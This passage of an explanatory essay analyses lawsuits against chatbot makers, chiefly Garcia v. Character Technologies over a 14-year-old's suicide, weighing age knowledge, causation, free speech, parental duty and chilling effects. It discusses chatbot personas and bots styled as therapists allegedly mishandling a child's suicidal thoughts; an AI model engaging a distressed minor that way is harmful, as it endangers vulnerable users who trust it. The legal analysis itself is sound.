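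State attorneys general also sued chatbot companies in 2026, with Kentucky suing Character.AI in January and eight states filing coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those that states had just settled with Meta. State suits don't replace families' suits. For example, legal observers cited in *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (California Courts Newsroom, 2026) say that Meta's settlement won't bind individual plaintiffs.

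### Age, causation, speech and parents

The defence that a company doesn't know which users are children is weak in Sewell's case, because he mentioned his age in his chats and the app was rated as suitable from age 12 until about July 2024. A duty of care can also cover what a company should have known. A tester for Garcia's side signed up with a date of birth exactly 13 years before that day. Garcia argues in the complaint that the industry knows such dates are unlikely to be accurate. A company that sees thousands of them could reasonably ask for more evidence of age.

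Causation is much harder to prove. Sewell's mental health declined after he started using Character.AI, but the timing alone doesn't show that the chatbots were responsible, because many things change in a 14-year-old's life. They didn't have to be the only cause, but a jury would have needed evidence that he would probably have lived if the company had taken more care. It would be harder still to show that a persona made the difference, since a plain assistant running on the same model might also have handled his suicidal thoughts badly. The company's records could help by showing which bots he turned to when in distress and how each replied.

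The free-speech objection is strong for some personas. In a passage quoted by the think tank AEI, the motion to dismiss pointed out that courts have repeatedly rejected negligence claims over allegedly harmful media, including cases in which a minor died by suicide. FIRE's page on the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis "cursory". The criticism is fair for interactive fiction, because the Supreme Court protected video games partly for their characters, dialogue and plot, and a role-play with Daenerys has all three. It is less convincing for therapist bots. A doctor's advice also consists of words, but a patient can sue if it is negligent. A court could therefore treat a chatbot's output as speech and still hold a company responsible for careless advice that it presents as therapy.

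Parents are responsible for their children too, but they can act only on what they know. The complaint says Sewell's parents delayed his use of the internet, warned him about strangers online, found him a therapist and took away his phone. They didn't know what he was doing on Character.AI, and Garcia says she would have stopped him if she had known. A company sees every conversation and can warn parents about dangers they wouldn't think to look for. Parents bear more of the responsibility when a company has clearly explained the risks and given them controls that work.

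### Would companies withdraw useful products?

The developers' lawyers warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to an Associated Press report on the Free Speech Center's website. The law professor Eric Goldman suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers could "extinguish the AI industry", but he also thinks early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

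Character.AI's history gives the milder warning some support. While facing lawsuits, it ended open-ended chat for minors, including harmless interactive stories. When it filed for bankruptcy, it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). But the company had other problems, including losing its founders and dozens of employees to Google in 2024, so its failure doesn't show that a duty of care would ruin a better-run company.

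A duty of care should also do less damage than a ban, because it requires only reasonable precautions. A company could keep its fictional characters, block sexual conversations with minors and make every character drop its role when a child seems to be in danger. If it can't afford to run a therapist bot to a professional standard, it can stop calling the bot a therapist and offer a plain chatbot that listens and helps the child find a person to talk to. Some children might be less willing to confide in it, but those who did would have less reason to think a therapist was looking after them.
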